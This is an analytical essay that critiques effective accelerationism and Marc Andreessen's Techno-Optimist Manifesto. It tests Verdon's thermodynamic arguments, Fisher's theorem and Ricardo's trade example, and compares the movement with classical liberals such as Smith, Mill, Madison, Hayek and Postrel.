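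The two tell the story in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a transcript of a 2023 discussion with the investor Marc Andreessen. They got on because they both disliked effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has many members who fear that AI could kill everyone. "Effective accelerationism" began as a joke at its expense. bayeslord also worried, more seriously, about having to live under worldwide surveillance and some form of world government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested in a 2019 paper that civilisation might need both to survive its own inventions.

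Verdon announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several people asked what it was. bayeslord thinks the vagueness helped. The founders published their principles but did not answer long critiques, so opponents had less to attack. bayeslord says the founders were busy and did not intend this as a strategy. Mill would still have thought it a poor way to find out whether the principles were true.

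In December 2023, soon after Verdon's anonymous account reached 50,000 followers, *Forbes* identified him, mainly by comparing recordings of his voice, and he confirmed it. He objected to being named, arguing that anonymity lets writers criticise powerful people without fear and have their ideas judged on merit. Liberals have long agreed, and Madison published *Federalist 51* under the name "Publius".

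### From heat to duty

Verdon set out the argument from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that he posted on Substack in July 2022 after conversations with the other founders. It has six steps:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into waste heat.
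2. Living things are good at this, and more copies of them do more of it, so life and evolution are examples of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation, because an intelligent creature can spot patterns that lead it to resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that consist of many people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
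5. Competition among varied organisations finds and uses resources better than central control does.
6. People should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe", towards bigger and smarter civilisations that use more and more energy.

Verdon credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land claims no moral purpose for the process, whereas Verdon thinks it is good and wants people to feel hopeful about it.

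It can be hard to tell how seriously Verdon means his grander phrases. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he says e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". He is obviously having fun there, but he makes the same claim soberly on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he says that arrangements of matter that acquire more free energy and give off more heat are "exponentially more likely".

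### What England's physics shows

The claim about matter comes from Jeremy England, a physicist then at MIT, who calls the idea dissipative adaptation. It builds on the second law of thermodynamics, which is that the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many ways a thing's atoms could be arranged without a noticeable difference. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop warms the cloth slightly, which raises the entropy. For the ball to roll back by itself, the atoms of the cloth would all have to push it the same way at the same moment.

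In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks made this exact. Suppose a system exchanges heat with surroundings at a steady temperature and goes from state A to state B, producing an amount of entropy *S* in those surroundings. Then

P(A → B) / P(B → A) = e^S

where P(B → A) is the probability of the same motion running backwards. For a billiard ball, e^S is so enormous that nobody will ever see the reversal.

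England used the relation to compare two outcomes, B and C, that could both follow from A. A simplified version comes from dividing one equation by the other:

P(A → B) / P(A → C) = [P(B → A) / P(C → A)] × e^(S_B − S_C)

If the two reversals are equally likely, the outcome that produces more entropy is more probable, and its advantage grows exponentially with the difference in entropy. Verdon relies on this result, but the reversals are rarely equally likely. Suppose B produces 10 more units of entropy than C, which would make B about 22,000 times likelier if the reversals were equally likely. If B's reversal is instead 160,000 times less likely than C's, C ends up about seven times likelier than B. Finding the more likely outcome therefore requires calculating the reversal probabilities, and for anything as complicated as a cell that means working through all the chemistry. England's full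 equation has more terms because it averages over huge numbers of atomic arrangements, but it poses the same difficulty.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds no mistake in England's derivation but argues that the theory predicts very little about life. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so the two planets receive roughly the same total sunlight and turn it into heat, yet only the Earth has life. Similarly, the sunlight that falls on a tree would end up as heat even if the tree weren't there. One reader replied that a tree dissipates more than bare soil. The author answered that this depends on details like the colour of the soil, and that a dark solar panel wired to a heater could probably dissipate more than the tree.

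In a 2015 article, which the same reader quotes, England himself warned that the likeliest result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A wine glass that hums when a singer hits the right note is absorbing energy from the sound, but if it absorbs too much, it shatters and stops humming. So England's work gives reason to think that, under some conditions, a steady supply of energy can favour structures that are good at absorbing it, but it does not follow that such structures will keep spreading or that they will be alive.

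England's theory gives even less reason to think that the universe has a preference. It applies to systems that receive energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source. Life is also a poor way to produce entropy. The entropy of a black hole grows with the square of its mass, so throwing a colony of bacteria's food into one creates far more entropy than letting the bacteria eat it. The LessWrong post describes an advanced civilisation that keeps two black holes from merging in order to save an inhabited star system. This would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could otherwise produce in many billions of years, but few people would say it was wrong.

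Verdon can avoid this result by changing what he measures. In a 2026 interview on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he says that "maximizing free energy capture" is the better measure of a civilisation's progress. This measure gives the sensible answer about food that falls into a black hole, because the food is of no use to anyone. But the exponent in Crooks's equation is the entropy produced, whether or not anybody captured useful energy, so the equation doesn't support the change that makes the new measure easier to accept.

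Verdon also appeals to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who thinks living things persist by predicting their surroundings. Friston's "free energy" is a statistical measure related to prediction error, which an organism tries to keep low, and it has little to do with fuel. Verdon says that reducing prediction error and getting fuel go together. This is plausible for an animal that has to predict where to find food, but it does not show that a civilisation must keep using more energy.

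### Fisher's theorem

Verdon supports his claim about competition with a theorem that the British statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. As Verdon puts it, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which measures how much its members differ. Fitness here means only how fast something multiplies.

Suppose three types of firm are equally common and grow each year by factors of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average is 1.1. A year later the fastest type makes up about 36 per cent of the total and the slowest about 30 per cent, so the new average is

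(1.0² + 1.1² + 1.2²) / (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2) = 3.65 / 3.3 ≈ 1.106

The average rose because the fast growers now count for more, although no firm got better at what it does. The gain of about 0.006 equals the variance, 0.00667, divided by the average, 1.1. The same formula works for any mix of types as long as each keeps its growth rate. If the growth factors were 1.09, 1.10 and 1.11, the gain would be a hundred times smaller, so Verdon is right that selection has little effect when everyone does the same thing.

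Now suppose that the fastest firms reach 1.2 by dumping waste in a river, which saves them money and makes the people downstream ill. The average still rises to 1.106, and the polluters still take a larger share each year. Growth in numbers can't measure what is good, because the calculation leaves out how a firm grows and whom it hurts. Tumour cells, for example, often multiply faster than healthy ones, and their growth harms the patient.

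The theorem also poses a problem for Verdon's wish to preserve variety. If no new types appear, the fastest of the three will make up nearly 99 per cent of the population after 50 rounds, and almost no variance will be left. Mutation supplies new types in nature, but an economy needs people to be able to start new firms, and a company with 99 per cent of the market has a strong incentive to stop them. Keeping the market open may therefore require a rule, such as a ban on cartels, and e/acc writers distrust that kind of intervention.

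### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Verdon does this when he goes from describing competition to telling people to follow the will of the universe. Even if his physics were correct, he would still need to show that people ought to want whatever physics makes likely. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will provide nutrients for younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

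One reply, which Verdon gives on Manifold, is that progress is "inevitable" and people don't have the power to stop it. But if that were so, nobody would need a movement to bring it about. The essay *Predictive power of dissipative adaptation* observes that someone who falls out of an aeroplane does not get to decide whether to obey gravity. If people can decide whether to follow the universe's preference, that preference can't be very strong. Verdon also worries that pessimists will make a bad future more likely by believing in it, which makes little sense if the outcome is fixed.

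He could say, as Land does, that the destination is certain and people only affect how we get there. He comes close to this on Manifold when he asks people not to "cause unnecessary suffering on the way there". Yet in the same interview he rejects suffering as a basis for ethics because it is not an objective quantity in physics. These positions are inconsistent. If suffering is a reason to avoid one route to the future, it is also a reason to avoid a future that contains a great deal of it.

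Another reply is that values have to compete. In the *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* discussion, Verdon says that in harsher times the cultures that produced growth came to dominate. On this view, what people call good and what helps their culture grow will end up much the same. That might explain why people hold the values they do, but empires that traded in slaves also grew, and their growth did not justify slavery. Verdon also complains that rich societies now face too little competition and so tolerate bad cultures. But he needs a test other than survival to call those cultures bad while they survive. He might answer that they will grow more slowly, but that assumes growth is the right test, which is the point in dispute.

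A better reply is that growth has produced everything people value. Speakers in the same discussion point out that technology made starvation and death in childbirth much rarer, and Andreessen says that fifty years of slow progress have deprived people of large gains in welfare. These are good reasons to want growth, but they depend on what growth does for human beings. Someone who wants growth because fewer mothers die has an equally good reason to oppose growth that kills them. Evolution has also produced things that aren't worth having, such as smallpox.

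Some supporters' views do not depend on the physics being right. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a newsletter by a veteran of the techno-optimist circles of the 1990s, agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, but expects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics. Verdon also writes of having "faith in the dynamical adaptation process". A liberal can tolerate this faith like any other, but people who do not share it will want a different reason for repealing a safety law.

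### Why regulators get things wrong

Verdon offers such a reason in the same list of points, and it does not depend on thermodynamics. He argues that regulators use simple models that predict a rule's effects only a step or two ahead, while society keeps changing and information gets distorted on its way up to the people in charge. If those people are corrupt or mistaken, everyone below them suffers. He thinks that even total surveillance would not solve this, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to a model that a human could understand. The argument closely resembles Hayek's knowledge problem, stated in the vocabulary of control engineering.

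His example is Covid. China chose one policy for the whole country, he says, while American states tried different ones and quickly learned how to limit the damage to the economy. He gives no figures for deaths or output. The virus also crossed state lines, so the states were not really separate experiments. Still, a country with fifty policies is more likely to notice that one of them is a mistake.

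The argument works best against detailed plans for the distant future and is much weaker against a general rule with a single, well-understood purpose. A forecaster can't say whether it will snow in Oslo on a particular day next January, but can say that January will be colder than July. In the same way, governments did not need a model of the whole economy to know that lead in petrol harmed children. The uncertainty also affects Verdon's own predictions. bayeslord calls it "laughable" to plan for thousands or millions of years, yet the *Notes* forecast where civilisation is heading on about that scale.

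Verdon accepts that more variance means "more potential for downside", but thinks the upside is worth it. That depends on whether society can limit the harm from failures. If ten laboratories test ten drugs in careful trials, one success can help everybody and the nine failures do limited harm. But suppose each of ten laboratories has an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing something that nobody can contain. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 per cent, and adding more laboratories raises it further.

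O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object less to the movement's faith in technology than to its "blind faith in markets to guide technological development". They want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth, so they disagree with Verdon about almost everything. They complain that he and his allies would run twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system and neglect social innovation altogether. The first complaint is weak because an old institution can still work. The second goes too far, since Verdon does suggest new kinds of state that would compete for members. Their objection to blind faith in markets is stronger, because firms will take too many risks when they can make others bear the consequences of their mistakes.

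### Many AIs or a few

In his later interviews Verdon often discusses who will control AI. The magazine Reason asks in its headline whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American right to bear arms. On Manifold he says the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, because a company or country that was far ahead could predict what everyone else would do and dominate them. He therefore wants developers to spread AI widely, for example by publishing models for anyone to use, and governments and AI companies to stay separate.

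Verdon's preference for many small AIs over one giant one is much closer to Madison than to thermodynamics, and physics doesn't support it. If one giant AI captured more free energy than a thousand small ones, it would score higher on Verdon's own measure. He prefers the thousand for a good liberal reason, which is that he wants "everybody to be in control of their own fate".

It is less clear that having many AIs would be safer. Rivals can restrain each other when each can see an attack coming and respond. That offers little protection if one person uses a freely available model to design a virus, because everyone else's AI can respond only after the virus has begun to spread. Madison backed up rivalry with legal powers, and competing AIs would likewise need laws about what their owners may do with them.

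Verdon debated some of this in 2026 with Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists the questions they discussed, including whether anyone can or should steer AI progress and who would benefit from open source. Buterin calls his view d/acc, which a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes as accelerating more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. A person can therefore share Verdon's fear of concentrated power without wanting to go as fast as possible.

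### What is left without the physics

Verdon's company, Extropic, builds what *Pushing compute to the limits of physics* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2025) calls "thermodynamic computers", a new kind of hardware for machine learning. Extropic may succeed, but engineers can use thermodynamics without drawing moral conclusions from it. In 2026 Verdon still ties progress to the second law of thermodynamics, though his tone has softened. He says he wants a "synthesis" with people who fear AI, and that humans and machines should adapt to each other's interests.

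If he dropped the physics, he would lose the claim that progress is inevitable, the idea that energy use measures how well a civilisation is doing, and any general duty to accelerate. He could still hold that intelligence need not be biological to matter, but he would have to defend that as a moral view.

His case for free speech would survive as well. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people need open discussion to find the best ways of organising themselves. He would extend free speech to language models because they may one day produce good ideas about how to run society. Like Mill, he values free speech as a way to correct errors, but he leaves out Mill's concern for people's own understanding.

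The arguments about human welfare, ignorant regulators and concentrated power do not depend on the argument from physics. They are ordinary political claims, and evidence can count for or against them in each case. Someone who accepted all three could want faster approval for new power stations and still support strict rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

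## How much of Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto is classical liberal?

Marc Andreessen shares many of Verdon's conclusions but leaves out the thermodynamics. As a student he helped write Mosaic, the browser that made the web easy for ordinary people to use, and he later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues for faster technological growth mainly on economic grounds. It has about 5,200 words in 15 parts, according to its entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

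Most of the manifesto's economics comes from classical liberals, and Andreessen agrees with them that markets should serve people. But he says almost nothing about rights, courts or limits on government, and he takes his ideas about courage and struggle from writers whom few liberals would consider their own.

### What he takes from liberal economists

Andreessen quotes Adam Smith's remark that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because they look after their own interests. He uses it much as Smith did, to show that markets can work without relying on kindness. He also judges markets by what they do for consumers, and measures abundance by falling prices because a lower price is like a pay rise for everybody who buys the product. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a new technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces,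 while everyone else gets the rest. Smith would have recognised this reasoning, though the figure is an average and can't show that any particular technology does more good than harm.

Smith trusted merchants less than Andreessen does. Andreessen writes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Smith observed that people in the same trade seldom meet, even for amusement, without conspiring against the public or scheming to raise prices. He thought no law could stop such meetings without violating liberty, and asked only that governments not encourage them. Both would oppose a licence that protects established firms, but Smith was less confident that competition would prevent collusion.

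Andreessen takes the knowledge problem from Hayek. He says that the people closest to the buyer have all the real information, that the centre "knows nothing", and that central planning must therefore fail. He does not mention that Hayek also attacked what he called the "religion of the engineers", as Farrell (2023) points out in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*.

Andreessen relies most heavily on David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Ricardo's example, a batch of cloth takes a year's work by 100 people in England and 90 in Portugal, while a batch of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. If the countries swap one batch for the other, England gets its wine for the work of 100 people instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 instead of 90. Andreessen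 infers from this that a properly free market guarantees high employment no matter how good technology becomes.

Ricardo's argument shows that people can gain from trading with more productive machines, but not that they will earn enough to live on. Suppose that in an hour a clerk can write 2 reports or answer 10 letters, while an AI system can write 100 reports or answer 1,000 letters. The clerk has a comparative advantage in reports, because in the time each report takes, she could answer 5 letters and the machine could answer 10. But if anyone can rent the machine for $1 an hour, a report sells for 1 cent and the clerk earns 2 cents an hour. She still gains from trade, since 2 cents buys 20 answered letters, twice what she could answer herself in that hour, but she could not live on it at today's prices. She would earn more if machines were scarce, but Andreessen wants to make intelligence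 "too cheap to meter", which would push her wage even lower.

He could reply that food and housing would become nearly free too, so people might do well on tiny wages, but that argument relies on abundance rather than jobs. Ricardo himself changed his mind about machinery, and in 1821 he added a chapter to his book arguing that it could harm labourers. Andreessen has better evidence from history. He notes that in 2019, after centuries of new machines, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. But those machines took over only some human tasks, so this is weaker evidence about machines that could take over nearly all of them.

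### Freedom, welfare and democracy

Andreessen also endorses free speech and free inquiry, and says that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". He wants them to be strong so they do not lose to autocracies. A classical liberal can agree, but would add that a strong government can threaten its own citizens, and Andreessen does not discuss what keeps a strong democracy liberal.

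Andreessen's idea of freedom is closer to the left-accelerationists' than to Hayek's. He concedes that machines take some choices away from people, but says the abundance they produce gives people more freedom to create their own lives. This is what Srnicek and Williams would call synthetic freedom, which Hayek would classify as wealth rather than freedom.

Like Hayek, Andreessen accepts a welfare system that "protects the vulnerable", but he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks recipients would be like "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Many liberals oppose a basic income because of what it would cost taxpayers, whereas Andreessen objects to how recipients would live, since he thinks "man was meant to be useful". A liberal who takes toleration seriously would let recipients decide for themselves how to live. Andreessen cites Milton Friedman on the infinity of human wants,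 but Friedman's negative income tax would have paid people whether or not they were useful.

### Land, Marinetti and Nietzsche

Andreessen credits Nick Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and uses it as the title of one part of the manifesto. He describes a circuit in which trade lowers prices, lower prices leave people with more money to spend, and their spending pays entrepreneurs to invent more. He wants this "upward spiral" to continue forever. Land describes a similar circuit, but Andreessen's depends on what consumers want at every step. Land also sees mankind as the temporary host of capitalism, whereas Andreessen says that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology.

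Andreessen takes Land's vocabulary but rejects Land's main claim, without explaining why it is wrong. He never considers what people should do if the machine stopped serving them, yet if it could not stop, his assurance that it serves them would be unnecessary. He ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that everyone is responsible for it. Land thinks nearly the reverse. Deutsch's view gives people a reason to ask which technologies to build first.

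Andreessen takes a passage on struggle from Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism, but says only that he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place". *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (Artefacts of Writing, 2025) identifies the lines as the seventh maxim of Marinetti's 1909 manifesto with one word changed. Andreessen replaces "poetry" with "technology" in the demand that it be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". He leaves out the neighbouring maxims, in which Marinetti glorifies war and promises to destroy museums and libraries. One can read the borrowed lines as florid praise of exploration. But they also make struggle a condition of beauty, whereas Adam Smith's baker provides good bread through peaceful trade.

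*Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, a pro-market review from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, approves of Andreessen's borrowings from Hayek and the economist Thomas Sowell but considers his quotation of Marinetti a mistake. It finds in Marinetti what the political scientist James C. Scott called "high modernism", the confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. Scott's examples included Soviet collective farms. If the review is right, Marinetti was a forerunner of the planners Andreessen opposes.

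Andreessen also names Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man as an enemy and quotes the description at length. The Last Man wants comfort, avoids risk, and believes he has discovered happiness. Yet elsewhere in the manifesto, Andreessen celebrates indoor heating and air conditioning and promises to make everything cheap, which would give the Last Man the comfort he wants. Nietzsche complains partly that everyone has become the same, and Mill had a similar fear. But Mill wanted to protect the eccentric, and he would have left alone people who prefer a quiet life.

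The heroic passages also clash with Sowell's "Constrained Vision", which Andreessen says he accepts and explains as taking people as they are, testing ideas, and letting people make their own choices. In the next part of the manifesto, "Becoming Technological Supermen", he calls for "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves". People who make their own choices may choose to transform themselves, so the two passages do not strictly contradict each other, but a reader could take either one as the manifesto's message.

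### The 56 patron saints

Andreessen ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work he recommends in place of footnotes. The table sorts them by what they are best known for. A person counts as classical liberal or libertarian if they argued for free exchange and limited government and either used one of those labels themselves or are usually given one by historians.

| Group | Number | Names |
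|---|---|---|
| Classical liberals and libertarians | 17 | Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Frédéric Bastiat, Ludwig von Mises, Friedrich Hayek, Israel Kirzner, Milton Friedman, David Friedman, Deirdre McCloskey, Thomas Sowell, Julian Simon, Johan Norberg, Marian Tupy, Matt Ridley, Virginia Postrel, Isabel Paterson, Rose Wilder Lane |
| Other economists and writers on growth or business | 11 | Joseph Schumpeter, Vilfredo Pareto, William Nordhaus, Paul Romer, Paul Collier, Joel Mokyr, Brad DeLong, Dambisa Moyo, Calestous Juma, Clayton Christensen, William Lewis |
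| Scientists, inventors and writers on technology | 11 | Ada Lovelace, John von Neumann, Richard Feynman, David Deutsch, Stephen Wolfram, Doug Engelbart, Buckminster Fuller, Ray Kurzweil, Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly, Louis Rossetto |
| Accelerationists | 3 | Nick Land, "Beff Jezos", bayeslord |
| Others | 14 | Friedrich Nietzsche, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, Bertrand Russell, James Burnham, George Gilder, Andy Warhol, James Carse, Martin Gurri, Neven Sesardic, Paul Johnson, Elting Morison, Frederick Jackson Turner, the account @PessimistsArc, and John Galt, the hero of a novel by Ayn Rand |

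Some of these classifications are debatable. Many people call Sowell a conservative, and one could add Galt or Rossetto, the libertarian co-founder of *Wired*, to the first group. Such changes would move the total by two or three.

Of the 17, all but Paterson and Lane are economists or writers on markets and progress. Locke, Mill, Madison, Constant and Humboldt are not among the 17. Some of those listed did make the liberal case for limited government. Bastiat argued in *The Law* (1850) that the law exists to protect life, liberty and property, and Paterson and Lane each published a book in 1943 defending individual rights against the state. Anyone who read all of Hayek would also find the case in *The Constitution of Liberty*.

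The count gives a fair idea of which liberals Andreessen recommends, but it can't measure their influence on him. Land is one of 56 names, yet a part of the manifesto takes its title from his phrase, while Bastiat is on the list but doesn't appear in the body of the text. Being listed also doesn't mean that a person agrees with Andreessen or with the others on the list.

The text itself is better evidence, and in it Andreessen never mentions rights, courts or a constitution. He calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", which might excuse the omission, since an essay on growth does not need a theory of law. But he also names socialism and statism as enemies and takes a position on basic income. Meyer (2023) rightly rejects the disclaimer in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

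Andreessen also counts "vetocracy", a system in which too many people can block a decision, as an enemy. He may be thinking of neighbours who delay a power station for ten years. But Madison deliberately gave the branches of government the means to block one another. Andreessen does not explain which vetoes should stay, though a liberal who wants fewer of them has to.

### The list of enemies

Andreessen believes that for six decades society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He gives twelve names for it, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". A few lines later he adds enemies that any classical liberal would share, such as authoritarianism, central planning, regulatory capture and speech control.

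Several of the twelve names refer to jobs in which people look for faults. Trust and safety staff at an online marketplace search for fraud, and a risk manager at a bank asks what would happen to its loans if house prices fell. Mill argued that people correct their mistakes through both experience and discussion, because they need discussion to interpret experience. Andreessen relies mostly on experience in the market, where a seller who loses customers must learn or close down.

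That works well when the buyer can tell something is wrong. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. The cans worked, so customers had no reason to complain, and manufacturers disputed the warning. Chemical companies later developed substitutes, which supports Andreessen's belief that more technology can solve the problems technology causes, but they had no reason to look for substitutes until critics found the problem.

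Andreessen's defence is that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". Mill would have approved of the distinction, since he thought the worst offence in a debate was to call one's opponents bad and immoral. Andreessen also does not call for banning the opinions he opposes, and Mill would have defended his right to attack them as fiercely as he liked.

He does not keep to the distinction, however. He opens by saying "we are being lied to" about technology, and later says fashionable elites want "more suffering and death". He says people who hold the bad ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a festering resentment that distorts their values, and he calls deaths that faster AI development could have prevented "a form of murder". If opponents are dishonest or sick, there is little point in checking whether they are right. Andreessen promises to explain to them that "their fears are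 unwarranted", but does not suggest that he might learn anything from them. Yet he also quotes Feynman as preferring questions that can't be answered to "answers that can't be questioned".

Andreessen would have a stronger case if he attacked only the power to forbid. Some of the ideas on his list have become laws that can stop an experiment before anyone learns from it, and Mill wanted people to be free to try things as well as to criticise them. But most ethicists and risk managers can only give advice, which a company can ignore.

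### How other supporters of markets responded

Some of the most useful replies came from writers who, like Andreessen, favor markets. Virginia Postrel, a former editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason* and one of the 56 "patron saints" the manifesto lists, reposted it but called manifestos "an inherently unintellectual genre". She had considered objecting to Marinetti's place on the list. She wrote that the Futurists were better artists than thinkers, and that Marinetti was an extreme case of the modernist urge to destroy the past instead of building on it.

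Postrel had worked out her own position in her 1998 book *The Future & Its Enemies*, which contrasts "stasis", a controlled society that changes only with a central authority's permission, with "dynamism", in which people experiment under predictable rules and nobody knows where the results will lead. Supporters of stasis include reactionaries, who want to return to the past, and technocrats, who want progress as long as it follows their plan. In Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024), the economist Lynne Kiesling traces dynamism to Hayek's idea that knowledge is dispersed.

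Postrel gives much more attention to rules than Andreessen does. Her Reason essay *The Bonds of Life* lists five features of the rules a dynamic society needs. Such rules let people act on their own knowledge; apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways; make promises enforceable; "protect criticism, competition, and feedback"; and leave room for groups to make more detailed rules of their own. She describes how the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966 and found he needed to pass a test in techniques he had spent 21 years replacing. His haircuts were a criticism of the old methods, and the licensing rule protected those methods from it. She thinks critics who use words need the same protection, because people who experiment have to find out when they have failed.

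Postrel also cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, whose overfishing in the 1970s threatened the stocks and led to violence. Their cooperative experimented for more than a decade and settled on a rota that gave every boat a turn at every site. National law allowed such arrangements, but the cooperative designed this one itself. The fishers achieved "sustainability", which is on Andreessen's list of enemies, through the kind of local trial and error he admires.

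Postrel told Kabaservice (2025), in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, that dynamism is a liberalism that values justice and freedom but puts learning first. If liberty matters chiefly because society learns from it, someone whose choices teach nobody anything has a weaker claim to it. Her demand for general rules reduces this risk, because such rules protect that person along with everyone else. In the same interview she distinguishes her idea from "American dynamism", a16z's phrase, which she takes to mean technology for national security and law enforcement. She also says that people want a future that preserves what they like about the past, whereas Marinetti wanted to break with the past.

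Postrel shares Andreessen's dislike of vetocracy. She argues that public hearings give a voice to activists and people with spare time, while most voters and customers have no say. This complicates the reply by Jason Kuznicki, editor in chief of the think tank TechFreedom, which she recommended to her readers. Powell (2023), in *The Future is a Conversation (w/ Jason Kuznicki)*, summarises him as arguing that nobody can plan or dictate the future, which emerges from bargaining among everyone with a stake in it. On that view, a person who worries about a new technology is taking part in progress, not opposing it. But bargaining can leave out people who aren't present, so Kuznicki's account needs fair rules about who takes part.

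The economist Joshua Gans argues that technology needs pessimists, because engineers make progress by fixing what someone has noticed is wrong with existing technology. He takes his example from Andreessen's own career. The internet existed for decades before the browser, which people built because the older tools were clumsy and frustrating. Gans concludes that a society of techno-optimists would probably be a society of "technological frustration". Andreessen could answer that a frustrated user who wants a better tool is still an optimist, unlike someone who wants no tool at all. That difference is real but hard to apply in advance. Molina and Rowland's warning threatened a whole industry's product, but it also led to better products.

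Others supported the manifesto, some with reservations. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (Faster, Please!), James Pethokoukis says that journalists mistook textbook economics for libertarian dogma. He points out that economists of the left and right agree that productivity drives long-run growth and that technology drives productivity. This defends the economic parts well, but it does not address Marinetti or the list of enemies. Pethokoukis also puts the burden of proof on "the defender of stasis". Classical liberals put a similar burden on anyone who wants to restrict a person, but they protect people who prefer stasis as much as those who prefer change.

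Robert Tracinski, who writes The Free Market Futurist, calls the manifesto "terrific" but says it needed an editor. He hears Ayn Rand in its praise of trains and skyscrapers, but objects that Andreessen lists aggression alongside ambition as though they were the same virtue. The distinction is central to the liberal case for trade, because an ambitious firm can succeed by serving its customers, without attacking anyone.

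The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, gives the most developed defence of techno-optimism, which he sees as a kind of humanism. He argues that technology gives humanity more choices, and he believes people should have as much choice as possible. He admits that more choice for a society can mean less for an individual, as in China, where the state has used networked cameras to watch its citizens. His optimism therefore depends on some form of liberalism winning in the end, so political institutions are essential to his argument in a way they are not to Andreessen's.

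Smith would also remove several items from Andreessen's list of enemies. He notes that the American government helped create the internet and the Covid vaccines, that a competent bureaucracy can approve a project faster than a court, and that the transistor came from the laboratories of a telephone monopoly. He also sees sustainability as one of the goals of innovation. Andreessen is less hostile to the state than his list suggests, since he says markets create the wealth to pay for basic research, welfare and defence. But he presents government mainly as something that markets pay for, while Smith thinks it also has to do some of the inventing.

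According to Kris Yotam's wiki, Andreessen blocked Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed him earlier in 2023, published counterarguments. Blocking a critic is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's praise for free discourse, though it is not censorship. He did take questions from Twitter users that October. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), he and his business partner discuss how technology can improve the quality of life and support marginalised communities, which are liberal and humanist reasons for wanting more of it.

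## Does Hayek's case for free markets support acceleration?

Accelerationists cite Friedrich Hayek more often than any other liberal. Land admires his instinct for spontaneous order, Verdon's case against regulators closely follows Hayek's, and Andreessen names him a patron saint. They can find real support in his books, because Hayek wanted people to be free to innovate without permission and sometimes praised rapid progress as warmly as they do. But his main argument is about who should make decisions, and it gives no reason to prefer the fastest possible change.

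### The price of tin

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) starts from the fact that nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on. A committee of experts might gather the scientific part, but a lot of useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper knows which ship has room this week, but the ship would have left by the time a ministry collected that fact. Planners also work from statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in location and quality and so lose the details the shipper relies on. Hayek therefore wants to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

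But the person on the spot knows little about the rest of the world, and Hayek thinks prices make up for this. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. The people who use tin do not need to know which happened, only that they should use less.

Suppose tin rises from $20 to $30 a kilogram. A cannery that puts 2 grams in each can now pays 6 cents a can for tin instead of 4. If a different coating costs 5 cents a can, the cannery will switch. An electronics maker that needs tin for solder and has no good substitute will pay the higher price. So the cannery gives up its tin to a firm that finds it harder to replace, although neither has heard of the other and nobody gave an order. Hayek calls this a "marvel", and says he chose the word to shock readers who take it for granted.

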